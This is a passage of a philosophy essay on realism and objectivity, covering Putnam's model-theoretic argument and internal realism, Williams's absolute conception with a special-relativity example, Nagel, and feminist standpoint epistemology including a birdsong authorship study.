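"A cat is on a mat" is true on both interpretations. "A cherry is on a mat" is false on both, because the cherry is not on the mat and the mat does not have the new relation to Felix. "Nothing is on a cherry" is true on both. Every other sentence in these words also has the same truth value on both. A simple sentence is true if the things it is about belong to the class, or the list of pairs, that goes with its predicate, and the swap changes the things and the class together. "Not" and "and" only build on simpler sentences, so they keep the truth values the same. "Every" and "some" do too, because the swap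 leaves nothing out and never puts one thing in the place of two. Three things can be arranged in six ways, so the usual interpretation has five alternatives here. With ten things there would be more than 3.6 million arrangements.

Watching Felix does not help us choose between the two interpretations, because if he walks off the mat, "A cat is on a mat" becomes false on both at the same moment.

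In his own example, in *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam changes only the nouns and keeps "is on" the same. He defines "cat\*" and "mat\*" by cases.

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as is actually so, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are quarks.

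No cherry is ever on a quark, so "A cat\* is on a mat\*" has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible world. Someone who knew only the circumstances in which people accept "A cat is on a mat" could not tell whether they meant that a cat is on a mat or that a cat\* is on a mat\*.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the truth of whole sentences settles what single words refer to, but realists need not think so. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in roughly this way. Under both interpretations, the cat and the mat are independent of anyone's mind.

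### An ideal theory that cannot be false

The general form of the argument is against the claim that an ideal theory might be false. It relies on *model theory*, a branch of logic in which a *model* of a theory is a collection of things and an interpretation of the theory's words that together make all the theory's sentences true.

1. Take a theory that is ideal by every test we could apply. It is consistent, simple and plausible, and all its predictions about what we observe are right. Suppose also that there are infinitely many things in the world, as the theory implies.
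2. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory of the standard logical kind has a model, and related theorems supply models of every infinite size.
3. Choose a model with exactly as many members as the world has things, and pair them off one to one.
4. Let each word of the theory apply to the things in the world whose partners it applied to in the model.
5. On this interpretation, every sentence of the theory is true of the world.

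Realists will object that this is not the interpretation we intend. Putnam asks what makes it unintended, since the theory passes every test when interpreted this way.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that observation does not rule out unintended interpretations of a theory. He imagines that God settles, for every observable thing and event, which observational words, such as "red" and "touches", apply to it. Putnam shows that the rest of the theory can still have a model that preserves all of these verdicts, while words for unobservable things, such as "electron", can apply to almost anything. He then runs the same argument with sensations in place of observable objects, which leaves the reference of "cat" unfixed as well.

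The realist must now either accept that our words refer to nothing in particular, which is hard to believe of "cat", or insist that a single interpretation is correct. The second option allows an ideal theory to be false, but the realist must then explain what makes that interpretation the correct one. Some philosophers say the mind has a basic power to grasp the right objects. Putnam thinks this labels the problem without explaining it, and that a realist who wants to treat people as part of nature cannot appeal to such a power.

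### "Just more theory"

The obvious answer for externalists about meaning is that causes pick out the right interpretation. "Cat" refers to cats because the causal chains that lead people to say "cat" start with cats, not cherries. Putnam had done as much as anyone to popularize this kind of answer.

Putnam replies that the word "causes" needs an interpretation too. Suppose we add to our theory the sentence "'Cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'". We can reinterpret "cause" as part of the swap, so that it stands for a relation between cherries and people's utterances. The new sentence is then true even though "cat" still refers to cherries. Putnam therefore calls the causal account "just more theory".

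Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks that this confuses an interpretation that makes our statement about causes true with one that conforms to the causal constraint. The swapped interpretation makes the statement true but does not conform to the constraint, because cherries do not cause people to say "cat". Michael Devitt had already made the same reply. A thermometer registers the temperature of the water it sits in because heat flows between them, and it would do so even if nobody had a word for heat.

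Lewis also explains why the dispute seems endless. Whenever realists describe what fixes reference, a challenger can ask what fixes the reference of the words in that description. Realists can never win under these rules, but their description may still be correct, and the reference of its own words may be fixed in exactly the way it describes.

Lewis does think Putnam has refuted one account of how words get their meanings, on which our whole vocabulary refers to whatever makes our total theory true. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and "committed" already have meanings. If our whole vocabulary were introduced in this way, no words would have had a meaning beforehand, and almost any world could make almost any theory true. Lewis concludes that what we say and think cannot by itself settle what we refer to.

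The logician Michael Resnick supports the distinction by arguing that Putnam's reasoning works only if every condition a model meets corresponds to some sentence in the theory. This is false, because Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. A model can therefore meet the condition of making all the theory's sentences true although no sentence in the theory expresses that condition.

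According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers now side with Lewis and Resnick, although Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended more elaborate versions of Putnam's argument. David Leech Anderson, in an abstract listed under PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, denies that Putnam required statements about causes to fix reference. He reads the argument as an attempt to reduce the realist's own position to absurdity. A realist who says that all our theories might be false must admit that our theory of causes might be, and so seems to have no right to rely on it. But realists can rely on there being causal connections without being certain of any theory about them. Putnam shows that we cannot prove from outside our language that our words refer to what we think they do, but it does not follow that they fail to.

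His reply is also in tension with his brain-in-a-vat argument, which depends on the brain's words having no causal connection with vats. Putnam can say that he uses "cause" there in its ordinary sense, within our own theory of the world, and objects only to philosophers who want the word to connect language with the world from outside. But a realist can use it in its ordinary sense too.

### Joints in nature

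Lewis himself relied less on causes than on G. H. Merrill's suggestion that some things and classes are more *eligible* to be meant than others, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but nobody would do so by accident. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, and metal things a more eligible one than green things. For Lewis, the best interpretation of our words makes as much of our theory true as it can while assigning eligible referents. These two aims can conflict, so even an ideal theory might be false.

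The proposal deals well with Putnam's cats\*. In the actual world, cats\* are cherries, which are a respectable class, but the property of being a cat\* depends on whether any cherry is on a tree, and no biologist would find such a property worth studying.

Lewis has to assume that nature has joints, and that they help settle what people mean even if nobody is thinking about them. Putnam would say that the first assumption brings back the ready-made world he set out to question. That is one reason Lewis cannot persuade him, but it does not make realism incoherent. If nature has joints, words can have definite referents, and the model-theoretic argument gives no reason to think it has none.

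### Internal realism

Putnam's alternative in this period was *internal realism*, which defines truth as *idealised* rational acceptability. A statement is true if it would be justified under the best possible conditions for judging it. The justification people actually have is not enough, because it may once have been reasonable to believe that the earth was flat, but this was never true, or the earth would have changed shape.

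Many readers took Putnam to mean what scientists would agree on if they kept inquiring forever, a view they associated with the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, says they should never have been confident of this reading. Ideal conditions for judging whether there is a chair in a study include being in the room with the lights on, but do not require the end of science.

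On this view, an ideal theory cannot be false, because truth consists in being ideal. The problem about reference also disappears. For Putnam, understanding a word means knowing how to use it and what would count as evidence for applying it. Within our language, "'Cow' refers to cows" is then as secure as any statement could be, and it makes no sense to ask, from outside every language, whether "cow" *really* refers to cows.

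He also denies that the world comes already divided into things. "'Objects' do not exist independently of conceptual schemes," he writes, because we divide the world into objects when we adopt a way of describing it. He credits Kant with being perhaps the first to hold such a view. But Kant's forms of space, time and understanding are the same for all human beings, while Putnam's schemes are plural and people can revise them. Putnam also sees no need for unknowable things in themselves. At the end of the 1977 paper he modifies Kant's image of knowledge as a play whose author also appears as a character. In Putnam's image, many authors write many versions, and the authors in the stories are the real ones. He says this would be crazy if the stories were fictions, but they are true.

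Putnam denies that the claim about objects means electrons would vanish along with the people who talk about them. Our theory of electrons implies that they do not depend on human beings, so anyone who accepts the theory should also accept that electrons would outlast us.

Musgrave's objection is harder to answer. Sankey sets it out in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* using a similar theory by Brian Ellis, and it applies to Putnam's theory as follows.

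1. "Electrons exist" is true if and only if electrons exist.
2. "Electrons exist" is true if and only if it would be ideally justified to believe that electrons exist.
3. Therefore electrons exist if and only if it would be ideally justified to believe that they do.

Musgrave considers this conclusion a form of idealism, since it ties the existence of electrons to facts about belief. But "if and only if" leaves open which side depends on the other. The equivalence might hold because conditions count as ideal only if they are good enough to detect any electrons there are. Putnam would then avoid idealism, but he could no longer use ideal conditions to explain what truth is, because he would need the facts about electrons to say which conditions are ideal.

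The same difficulty comes up in a case that nobody can now investigate. Either Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock or he did not. An internal realist can say that he did if a friend awake beside the bed would have been justified in thinking so. Most people would add that the friend would have been justified *because* Socrates sneezed. If so, the sneeze explains the justification, as realists have always said.

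### What Putnam gave up and what he kept

Putnam renounced internal realism around 1990. Sankey dates the change to a conference at St Andrews that year and traces it to Putnam's new interest in perception. Putnam came to think he had assumed a version of Descartes's picture, with the brain in place of the soul. If we are directly aware only of states inside us, it is a mystery how our words could refer to anything outside. He turned to what William James had called *natural realism*, the view that a person looking at a cat perceives the cat itself, not an inner stand-in for it. In his intellectual autobiography, published in 2015, he wrote that the fear of having no access to reality outside our heads "can be dismissed as a bad dream".

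Critics had often complained that Putnam had not refuted *their* kind of realism, and in the same autobiography he said that he now sympathised with them.

Putnam kept some of his earlier arguments. He was still using counting examples like Ernie and Maxi's in 2004. He also kept the model-theoretic argument, but according to Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference objection*, he now used it against theories on which we perceive only inner items. Reynolds thinks this makes better sense of Putnam's old reply about causes. Someone who perceives only inner items has difficulty saying how "cause" could stand for a relation among outer things, while someone who sees a cat knock over a vase does not. Reynolds concludes that anyone who wants a causal theory of reference should also accept direct perception. The embedded knower, who handles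 things and watches what happens, is then in a better position than the model-theoretic argument allowed.

### Saying that there is no God's-eye view

Putnam's critics often ask what standpoint he is speaking from when he says that there is no God's-eye view. If the claim is true of all knowers and all descriptions, it seems to come from the standpoint he says nobody can have. If it is true only within his own scheme, others can keep their own schemes. *Putnam and the "God's-Eye View"* similarly argues that internal realism is either a substantial metaphysical claim, which contradicts his rejection of the God's-eye view, or too weak to count as much of a realism.

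Putnam can make at least part of his case against a God's-eye view without claiming to have one, because his model-theoretic argument starts from the realist's own assumptions. The argument uses concepts to point out a contradiction in the idea of a view from outside all concepts. Similarly, a person can prove that no flat map shows the whole earth without distortion, and the proof does not require an undistorted map.

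The second half of the dilemma need not worry Putnam much either. He never thought that all schemes are equally good, and he allows that there are objective, if changing, standards of rationality. A claim made from within a scheme can therefore be better or worse supported, and others can have reasons to accept it.

The objection is more serious for conceptual relativity. Putnam says that Ernie and Maxi describe the *same* bag in two equally good ways. This requires a way to identify the bag and its contents that isn't exclusive to one of them. He can avoid a God's-eye view by speaking both languages and translating between them, as people do every day. But if the translation works, Ernie and Maxi were never in conflict, and the realist seems right that they had chosen different languages.

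### Realism as a hypothesis

Putnam thought that realists could not even state their position without pretending to see the human situation from outside. Sankey (2003), in *Scientific Realism and the God's Eye Point of View*, replies that scientific realism needs no such vantage point. It is a hypothesis people put forward about their own activities, that scientists aim to discover the truth about a world that does not depend on them and often succeed. The usual argument for realism is that it best explains why scientific theories work so well. Whether or not that argument is good, people can make it from a human point of view.

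Sankey's realism is also more modest than the realism Putnam attacks. Like Devitt, he requires only that things such as stones, trees and electrons exist independently of what anyone thinks. He doubts that the idea of one complete description of the world makes sense, and he sees no need for a fixed totality of objects. Ian Hacking had similarly argued that a table and the atoms in it both exist independently of us, although no set of atoms is identical with the table.

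Sankey adds that, in a perfectly good sense, people can take an outside view of a knower. The piping plover, a North American shorebird, protects its young by pretending to have a broken wing and leading intruders away from the nest. Carolyn Ristau found that the birds keep track of where an intruder is going and distinguish people who have behaved dangerously before from people who have not. She did not have to be a plover to compare what the bird registered with what was happening on the beach. Sankey sees no reason why scientists cannot study human beings in the same way, and psychologists already do when they measure how reliable eyesight or memory is.

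The comparison has a limit, which Sankey accepts in part when he says that such an outside view is neither certain nor all-knowing. Ristau had human eyes and human concepts that the plover lacks, but a psychologist who studies people has only the senses and concepts that people have. One person can stand outside another's perspective, and researchers can build instruments that detect what human senses cannot, but Putnam was right that nobody can check human concepts without using human concepts. This is a problem for realists only if they want a guarantee that they have described the world correctly. Lewis, Devitt and Sankey do not want one, and after 1990 Putnam no longer thought that realism had to supply one. They can all agree that people discover facts that do not depend on people. It is less clear whether investigators with very different bodies, interests and starting concepts would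 end up with the same description of those facts.

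## The case for a perspective-free description of the world

Bernard Williams thought that investigators with very different bodies and interests could, in principle, arrive at the same description of the world. In *Descartes*, Williams (1978) called this description the absolute conception. His investigators are not detached observers, since they learn about the world from where they are, but he claimed that some of what they learn does not depend on where they learned it. Someone who agrees with him can accept the interaction claim in full, and perhaps the constitution claim too, while denying that the perspective claim holds for everything we know.

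On Williams's reading, Descartes relied on God to justify a perspective-free conception of the world, because God cannot be wrong about how things are and has given us some insight into it. Williams did not believe in God and wanted to know whether the idea could be defended without God.

### Knowledge of what is there anyway

"Knowledge is of what is there anyway," Williams writes. If I know there is milk in the fridge, the milk would have been there even if I had not looked.

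1. If people have knowledge, it is knowledge of a reality that does not depend on their knowing it.
2. Suppose that two people both have knowledge but represent the world differently. There must then be a coherent account of why their representations differ and how they are related.
3. That account requires a wider conception of the world, which contains both people and their representations.
4. The wider conception is itself a representation. If it is knowledge, it must also be possible to explain how it relates to every other representation that is knowledge.
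5. So if knowledge is possible, a conception that relates all these representations to one another and to the world must be possible too.

In Williams's simplest example, two people are just in different places. In another, two astronomers correctly predict the movements of the planets using different but geometrically equivalent systems. Anyone who understands the geometry can explain why both are right, including the astronomers themselves if they stand back from their own systems.

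The last step is the weakest. Even if any two views fit into some wider view, there may be no single view that includes them all, just as every whole number has a larger one but there is no largest. Williams needs a reason to think that the series of wider views converges on a single view, and the concept of knowledge alone does not provide one.

*Williams' absolute conception* (2010), a blog post by a philosophy lecturer, questions whether we need the series of wider accounts. It argues that someone who knows that a cat called Sootica is in her basket already understands which fact that knowledge is about, and that an account of how it relates to other people's representations would not make this clearer. This seems right about Sootica, but the wider account matters when two people who both seem to be right appear to contradict each other.

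### Empty or local

Williams saw a dilemma in his own conclusion. If we can say only that the absolute conception describes whatever our representations represent, it is empty and does not help us relate those representations to one another. If we give a definite picture of the world, a critic can say that this picture is just another of our own representations and that we have no right to rank it above the others.

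Williams accepts that our picture of the world is our own but denies that all our concepts depend on us to the same degree. Once we know roughly how light and eyes work, we can explain why something looks one colour to people and another to a different species without treating colour as a quality of the thing. Williams grants that grass was green before there were animals to see it, but he compares "green" with "amusing". An event that nobody saw might have been amusing, yet the word reflects human tastes. Philosophers call qualities like colour *secondary* and qualities like size and shape *primary*, and Williams thinks only primary qualities belong in a description of the world as it is without observers.

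He takes from Charles Sanders Peirce the idea of a final opinion that scientists would reach if they continued their inquiries long enough. This opinion must contain more than the little that very different observers could all accept, "like some cosmic United Nations resolution". It has to explain why the world appears as it does from more local standpoints, and help to explain how creatures like us could arrive at it. These explanations give it some content. They are also a reason to rank it above the local views, which do not explain it.

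John McDowell thinks the dilemma returns here. If "science" means whatever method gives us access to reality, the appeal to science is empty, and if it means what people do in certain laboratories, it is local. But Williams can reply that laboratory results explain what people observe elsewhere, and we can check this case by case. Unlike Descartes, he does not require certainty, and he thinks we might have the absolute conception without knowing it.

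### Descriptions that add up

The British philosopher A. W. Moore gave a more exact definition in *Points of View* (1997). A representation is anything with a content that makes it true or false. It is *absolute* if its content can be combined with that of any other possible representation by simple addition. If one person truly says "I am English" and another truly says "I am German", nobody can combine the two statements by saying "I am English and I am German". Anyone combining them first has to remove the standpoint, for instance by replacing each "I" with a name. Anyone can add "Water contains hydrogen" to whatever else they know without such a change.

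Moore returned to the argument in *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, a chapter of Thomas (2007), *Bernard Williams*. His example is two people in the same place six months apart, the first of whom knows that it is humid and the second that it is snowing. To state what they know between them, we have to mention the dates. Moore's general principle is that, for any two pieces of knowledge, it must be possible to indicate what makes both true. If they come from incompatible standpoints, whoever indicates this cannot be speaking from either.

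Moore also rejects the common misreading that Williams believed one special set of concepts was waiting for scientists to discover. Quine compared rival scientific theories to two ways of finding the diameter of a solid ball, one using callipers and the other using a tape measure to find the circumference and dividing by pi. Moore thinks there could similarly be several incompatible ways of describing the world from no point of view, and that scientists who use one could still say what makes the others true. Putnam's three accounts of the line are therefore less of a problem for Williams than for someone who believes in one complete description.

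In *Cats Whiskers*, a review of Moore's *Points of View* in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor objects to the choice of examples. He argues that words like "I" and "today" affect what a sentence says, whereas objectivity concerns whether it is true. What I mean by "it's raining" depends on where and when I say it, but there is nothing subjective about the rain. "Red is warmer than green" is a better candidate for subjectivity, and it contains no such word. Moore's test separates sentences that anyone can use to state a given fact from those that only people in the right position can use. Fodor is right that this does not separate fact from opinion, but it is closer to what the perspective claim is about.

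A more radical critic could reject the assumption that all knowledge is of one world. Nelson Goodman held that some true descriptions conflict and are best regarded as describing different worlds. Without claiming to refute this, Moore replies that people who deny that knowledge is of an independent reality are using different concepts of knowledge and reality, much as someone who says that two straight lines can join the same two points is not using Euclid's concepts. This protects Williams's first premise but leaves open whether we should keep the concepts it relies on, since physicists found good reasons to prefer other geometries to Euclid's. Defenders of Williams therefore have to show that thinking in terms of one world works well.

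### Five years or four

Special relativity gives defenders of a perspective-free description a good example. A spaceship flies past the Earth at a steady 0.6 of the speed of light and later passes a beacon that is 3 light-years from the Earth and at rest relative to it. According to people on Earth, the two events are 3 light-years and 5 years apart. According to the pilot, both happen just outside the window, so they are in the same place, and the ship's clock, which works as well as the one on Earth, shows 4 years between them.

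If we measure time (*t*) in years and distance (*x*) in light-years, and write *v* for an observer's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, we can convert the Earth's figures into that observer's:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*) / √(1 − *v*²) and *x*′ = (*x* − *vt*) / √(1 − *v*²).

For the pilot, √(1 − 0.36) is 0.8, so the time is (5 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 4 and the distance is (3 − 3) / 0.8 = 0. Someone flying at the same speed in the opposite direction gets a different time and distance, but the time squared minus the distance squared is 16 for all three observers.

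| Observer | Years between the events | Light-years between the events | Years² − light-years² |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | 5 | 3 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| Pilot of the ship | 4 | 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| Pilot flying the other way | 8.5 | 7.5 | 72.25 − 56.25 = 16 |

The square root of 16 gives the *interval* between the events, 4 years. Each observer can calculate it from their own measurements and work out what the others will measure. Tom Clark, in *Review of The Blind Spot, Part 1*, cites such intervals as a case where physicists show that our measurements depend on our standpoint and then get beyond it. He defends this kind of objectivity as an ideal against Frank, Gleiser and Thompson, even though nobody can literally take a God's-eye view.

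This is a small version of what Williams asked for. One description includes all three observers and their motions, and explains why their figures differ. It also passes Moore's test. We cannot add both "The events are 5 years apart" and "the events are 4 years apart" to one description until we say relative to whom, but everyone can add that the interval is 4 years. The observers can find this by comparing measurements and doing the algebra, without leaving their own standpoints.

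Invariance shows that the difference between 5 years and 4 comes from the observers' motion, so neither figure describes the two events alone. Inferring that whatever does not vary belongs to the world as it is anyway is harder, because a quantity is only ever invariant across some range of observers. The three observers here differ only in their motion. Physicists before Albert Einstein thought everyone would agree on the time between two events, since nobody they could compare was moving fast enough to show otherwise. Comparing a wider range of observers could show that the interval varies too, and some readings of quantum physics deny that observers' results always fit into one description. Even in Einstein's own later theory, the simple subtraction works only where gravity is negligible. Near a massive body, physicists have to add up tiny intervals along a path.

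Kant could have accepted the whole table because, like his rainbow example, it concerns only differences among observers who could all be human. Testing his claim about the standpoint that humans share would require a comparison with investigators who sense and think quite differently, and nobody has met any.

Cottingham's *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* raises for Williams the problem that Lorenz faced, of whether useful faculties are also accurate. Descartes could trust the intellect because he thought God had made it fit for finding the truth. Williams accepted Darwin's account of human origins instead, so Cottingham asks why he should expect scientists to converge on the truth and not on a useful mistake. Relativity gives part of an answer, as atomic physics did for Lorenz, because physicists who accepted it gave up a belief about time that seems natural to almost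 everyone. But this does not rule out the possibility that our faculties are all wrong together.

### The view from nowhere

The philosopher Thomas Nagel treats objectivity as a matter of degree. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says that a view is more objective the less it relies on a person's make-up and position in the world, or on the kind of creature they are. We reach a more objective view by stepping back from the one we have and forming a new conception that includes it. For example, a bath may feel cold to someone who has just come out of a sauna. That person can realise that it feels cold only because of the sauna, then measure the temperature with a thermometer, then learn how the motion of molecules explains both the thermometer reading and the feeling.

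In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel says that nobody can reach the view the title describes, because however far we step back, some part of us is left out of what we see. He also doubts that the most objective view is always the best one. Someone might know everything about a cockroach's nervous system and still not know how scrambled eggs taste to it. If they do taste of something to the cockroach, that taste is as real as the eggs, and an account that leaves it out is incomplete.

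Another of Nagel's puzzles is about the self. A complete description of the world that uses no words such as "I" or "here" mentions everybody, including Thomas Nagel, but it seems to leave out which of these people I am. Moore would answer that standpoints belong to representations and not to facts. Schmidt's statement "I am German" is true simply because Schmidt is German, and there is no further fact that only Schmidt can state.

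Williams had already considered the objection about experience. He argues that we find out what someone's pain is like only by imagining ourselves in their position, so it is a mistake to treat the painfulness as a hidden object that a complete description should list. The description should instead include the fact that the person is in pain. Williams thinks the physical facts may settle whether someone is in pain, but admits he does not see how. His reply explains why the absolute conception leaves out the taste of eggs, but it does not show that the conception is complete.

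Nagel is a realist, but he also accepts a version of the limit claim. He imagines a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. People there could never understand the equations of electromagnetism, but the equations would still be true. There may likewise be truths that we could never understand. Nagel therefore disagrees sharply with Putnam, who held in his internal realist period that the idea of a truth nobody could be justified in believing, even under ideal conditions, made no sense.

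### Putnam and Williams on convergence

Putnam criticised the absolute conception, including Williams's treatment of colour, in the chapter "Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World" of *Renewing Philosophy* (1992). If a red surface looks grey to a colour-blind person, Putnam says, that person is mistaken. He cites Jonathan Westphal's proposal that a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours, which would be true of grass whether or not anyone was looking. Williams could accept this without giving up much, because the proportions of light would belong in the absolute conception and the word "green" would still depend on how human eyes work.

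Putnam's main objection is about meaning. Williams wanted the absolute conception to help explain how people come to have their various views of the world. A physicist might be able to predict that someone will make certain marks and noises, but that prediction would not establish that the noises describe anything or express a view.

Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, replied that we can use words to refer to things without explaining how they refer. An astronomer can state the distance to the Sun without a theory of reference. If physics cannot supply such a theory, it follows only that the theory is not part of the absolute conception, and Williams says he never claimed it was. He adds that he did not mean to describe the world without concepts. He thought we could find out, from inside our own thinking, that some of our concepts depend less on our peculiarities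 than others do.

In *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (2001), Putnam said that Williams had misunderstood him, and restated the objection using Williams's own premises.

1. The absolute conception is what human and alien scientists would converge on because things are that way.
2. To converge on something is to come to believe the same thing.
3. Williams follows Quine and Davidson in holding that there is no fully determinate fact about what people believe. Different schemes of interpretation can fit everything they say and do.
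4. So whether humans and aliens have converged depends on the choice of scheme.
5. So whether a description is absolute depends on it too, and absoluteness is itself a matter of perspective.

Putnam also assumed that the absolute conception is meant to describe the whole world. If so, it must include the fact that "the Sun" refers to the Sun, and Williams agreed that nobody could reduce that fact to physics.

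The argument about convergence is weaker than it looks. In the swapped interpretations that Putnam used against metaphysical realism, the word "cat" can refer to cherries while every sentence keeps its truth value. Humans and aliens could therefore agree on which sentences to accept even if nothing settled which objects their words referred to. Putnam accepts that indeterminacy about single words would be harmless if the conditions for asserting whole sentences were determinate. But Williams had allowed indeterminacy about whole sentences too, so he would have to exempt the sentences of physics. In 1978 he said that a realist must hold that physical theory escapes the indeterminacy that affects the interpretation of minds. Putnam can fairly ask what justifies this exemption, since physicists express their theories in sentences that they believe.

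Putnam's point about completeness is a stronger objection. The third step of Williams's argument requires the wider conception to contain both people *and their representations*. Marks and noises are representations only because they mean something. If the absolute conception does not include an account of meaning, it cannot contain them as representations, and so cannot serve the purpose for which Williams introduced it.

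Moore's weaker version avoids this problem because it requires the absolute conception only to describe what makes each piece of knowledge true. Suppose a student believes that water contains hydrogen because she read it in a reference book. We can explain her belief by mentioning the book, but to explain how she *knows* it, we also have to mention that water does contain hydrogen. The absolute conception supplies this fact, and we explain the rest in psychological and historical terms that belong to a human standpoint. On this version, the absolute conception does not describe everything, but its descriptions do not depend on who gives them.

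In his lecture, Williams also suggested that Putnam took the absolute conception to be *better* than more local ones, which Putnam denied. Williams thought it would be of little use for understanding our own activities, including science and philosophy, because that requires concepts from our own culture and history. *Is Knowledge What It Claims to Be?* (2013) defends something close to the absolute conception but rejects Williams's view that philosophy can never escape its perspective.

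Williams's point holds for the spaceship too. People on Earth who want to celebrate the day it reaches the beacon need to know that it will arrive 5 years after passing them. The interval of 4 years is the same for everyone, but if they went by it, they would celebrate a year early.

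## Situated and perspectival knowledge

Williams wanted a description of the world that would not depend on who gave it. Several feminist theorists and philosophers of science doubt that people could ever give such a description, but they do not conclude that all opinions are equally good. They have tried to work out what objectivity could be for people who always investigate from a particular position.

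### The god trick

In *Situated Knowledges*, the American feminist theorist Donna Haraway (1988) called the pretence of seeing "everything from nowhere" the "god trick". Putnam argued that a standpoint outside all human concepts makes no sense. Haraway was more interested in how pretending to have one lets people avoid being asked where they stand or whom their account serves.

Haraway discusses the book that marked the National Geographic Society's centenary. One chapter, on outer space, shows colour pictures of the planets, and the next, on "inner space", shows immune cells attacking viruses. Technicians assembled the planet pictures from digital signals and enhanced their colours, and instruments such as electron microscopes produced the pictures of cells, but readers seem to be seeing the objects directly. Haraway thinks people should learn how each device produces its images, just as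 she wondered on walks with her dogs how things look to an animal with little colour vision and a huge part of its brain devoted to smell.

This doesn't make the pictures false. Someone who knows how the technicians assigned the colours can work back to the signals, much as someone who knows a thermometer's starting temperature can correct for it. Haraway seems to want something like this when she says that objectivity lets us "become answerable for what we learn how to see". Her slogan that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" is harder to accept, because careless observers have a partial perspective just as careful ones do. She does add that not just any partial perspective will do.

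She rejects relativism for a similar reason. A relativist who declares all positions equal has compared them from no position in particular, so relativism is another god trick. She also warns against romanticising the views of people with little power, because although she thinks they are more likely to notice the trick, seeing well from below is a skill that has to be learned. Moore's absolute representations can be added together, but she distrusts wholes made by summing partial views. She hopes instead for partial translation between communities. She still wants faithful accounts of a real world, but says little about how to recognise them.

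### Strong objectivity

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), the American philosopher Sandra Harding proposed a method for exposing values that all researchers share. Having other researchers repeat an experiment removes the influence of values on which they differ, but not of shared values. Suppose that a hundred laboratories measure the same bath with thermometers from one factory, all of which read 2 °C too high. Averaging will mostly cancel the laboratories' separate mistakes, but the result will still be about 2 °C too high, and the close agreement will make it look trustworthy. Detecting the error requires a thermometer from another factory.

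Harding therefore thinks that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak. Her *strong objectivity* requires researchers to study themselves and their own society as critically as they study anything else. She argues that they can do this best by taking their questions from the lives of people their society has pushed to the margins. In an example she borrows from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women have done most of the work of feeding, washing and nursing other people, which frees some men for abstract work. The better the women do it, the less those men notice that it is work. Someone who starts from these women's daily lives will ask why one group does this work and how it affects the economy, and the answers will concern men as well.

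Harding allows that men can ask these questions too. Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker, but both learned something by thinking from those positions. She thinks marginal lives supply problems and research agendas, but not the solutions.

A profession's blind spots are easier to find than those of Kant's human standpoint, because people outside the profession can point them out.

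Harding goes further than this argument allows when she says that scientists never study trees or electrons "untouched by human concerns", only objects that society has already given a meaning. Botanists do inherit their concepts from earlier botanists, but that gives the concept of a tree a social history without making the tree a social object. Stove's complaint about touching a stone applies here too.

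### The advantage thesis

Philosophers often state *standpoint theory*, the view that Harding defends, loosely. Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, separates three claims.

- *Situated knowledge*: differences in people's social situations, such as their race and gender, make a difference to what they can justifiably believe.
- *The standpoint thesis*: justification depends on socially situated perspectives, and oppressed and privileged people have different ones.
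- *The epistemic advantage thesis*: experiencing oppression can lead to more justification, or better justification.

The third claim does not assume that all women have something essential in common. Belonging to an oppressed group is neither necessary nor sufficient for the advantage, which people have to earn by thinking critically about their experience. The claim may also apply only to some subjects. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists the usual ones, including whether an action is oppressive, what oppression is like, what causes it and how to resist it. Oppressed people are expected to have an advantage on these subjects because they have more informative experiences, stronger incentives to learn, and contact with others who also know about them.

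With these restrictions, the thesis is plausible. A wheelchair user probably knows better than the city's architects which shops have a step at the door. The architects could find out by asking or going to look, but they have not needed to.

The thesis is rarely tested, partly because researchers mean different things by it. Jeong (2024) calls it ambiguous and distinguishes it from the *epistemic diversity thesis*, which says that a socially mixed group makes more progress because its members think differently. The diversity thesis doesn't require anyone to be in a better position than anyone else.

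Primatology, often called a feminist science, is the favourite example. *Observing Primates* credits the field's openness to feminist values with helping researchers understand primates in more complex ways. In *Primate Visions* (1989), Haraway examined the field's feminist reputation, asking how researchers' culture shaped their theories and methods. A January 2026 ProSocial World essay on the book argues that primatologists now also need queer and decolonial perspectives. But there is no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of who was watching from the effects of longer field studies and better methods.

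Research on birdsong allows a cleaner comparison. Biologists long treated song as a male trait, but recent studies find that females sing in about two thirds of songbird species. *The Role of Diversity in Science* matched 59 papers on female song, published between 1997 and 2016, with papers on birdsong in general from about the same date and, where possible, the same journal. It then counted the authors.

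| | Papers on female song | Matched papers on birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| Women among first authors | 40 of 59 (68%) | 26 of 59 (44%) |
| Women among last authors | 19 of 45 (42%) | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Women among all authors | 90 of 166 (54%) | 64 of 172 (37%) |

If gender and topic were unrelated, a gap as large as the one between first authors would occur less than one time in a hundred. The gap between last authors, who usually lead the laboratory, could easily be due to chance. The researchers mostly judged gender from names. When they counted only the authors whose gender they could confirm, the figures for first authors were 68 and 47 per cent, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

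The comparison shows who studied female song, but it does not show whose claims about it were correct. Experiencing discrimination does not help a woman determine whether a female wren sings. The result therefore supports the diversity thesis much better than the advantage thesis, though it does not establish that female song would have remained neglected if fewer women had entered the field.

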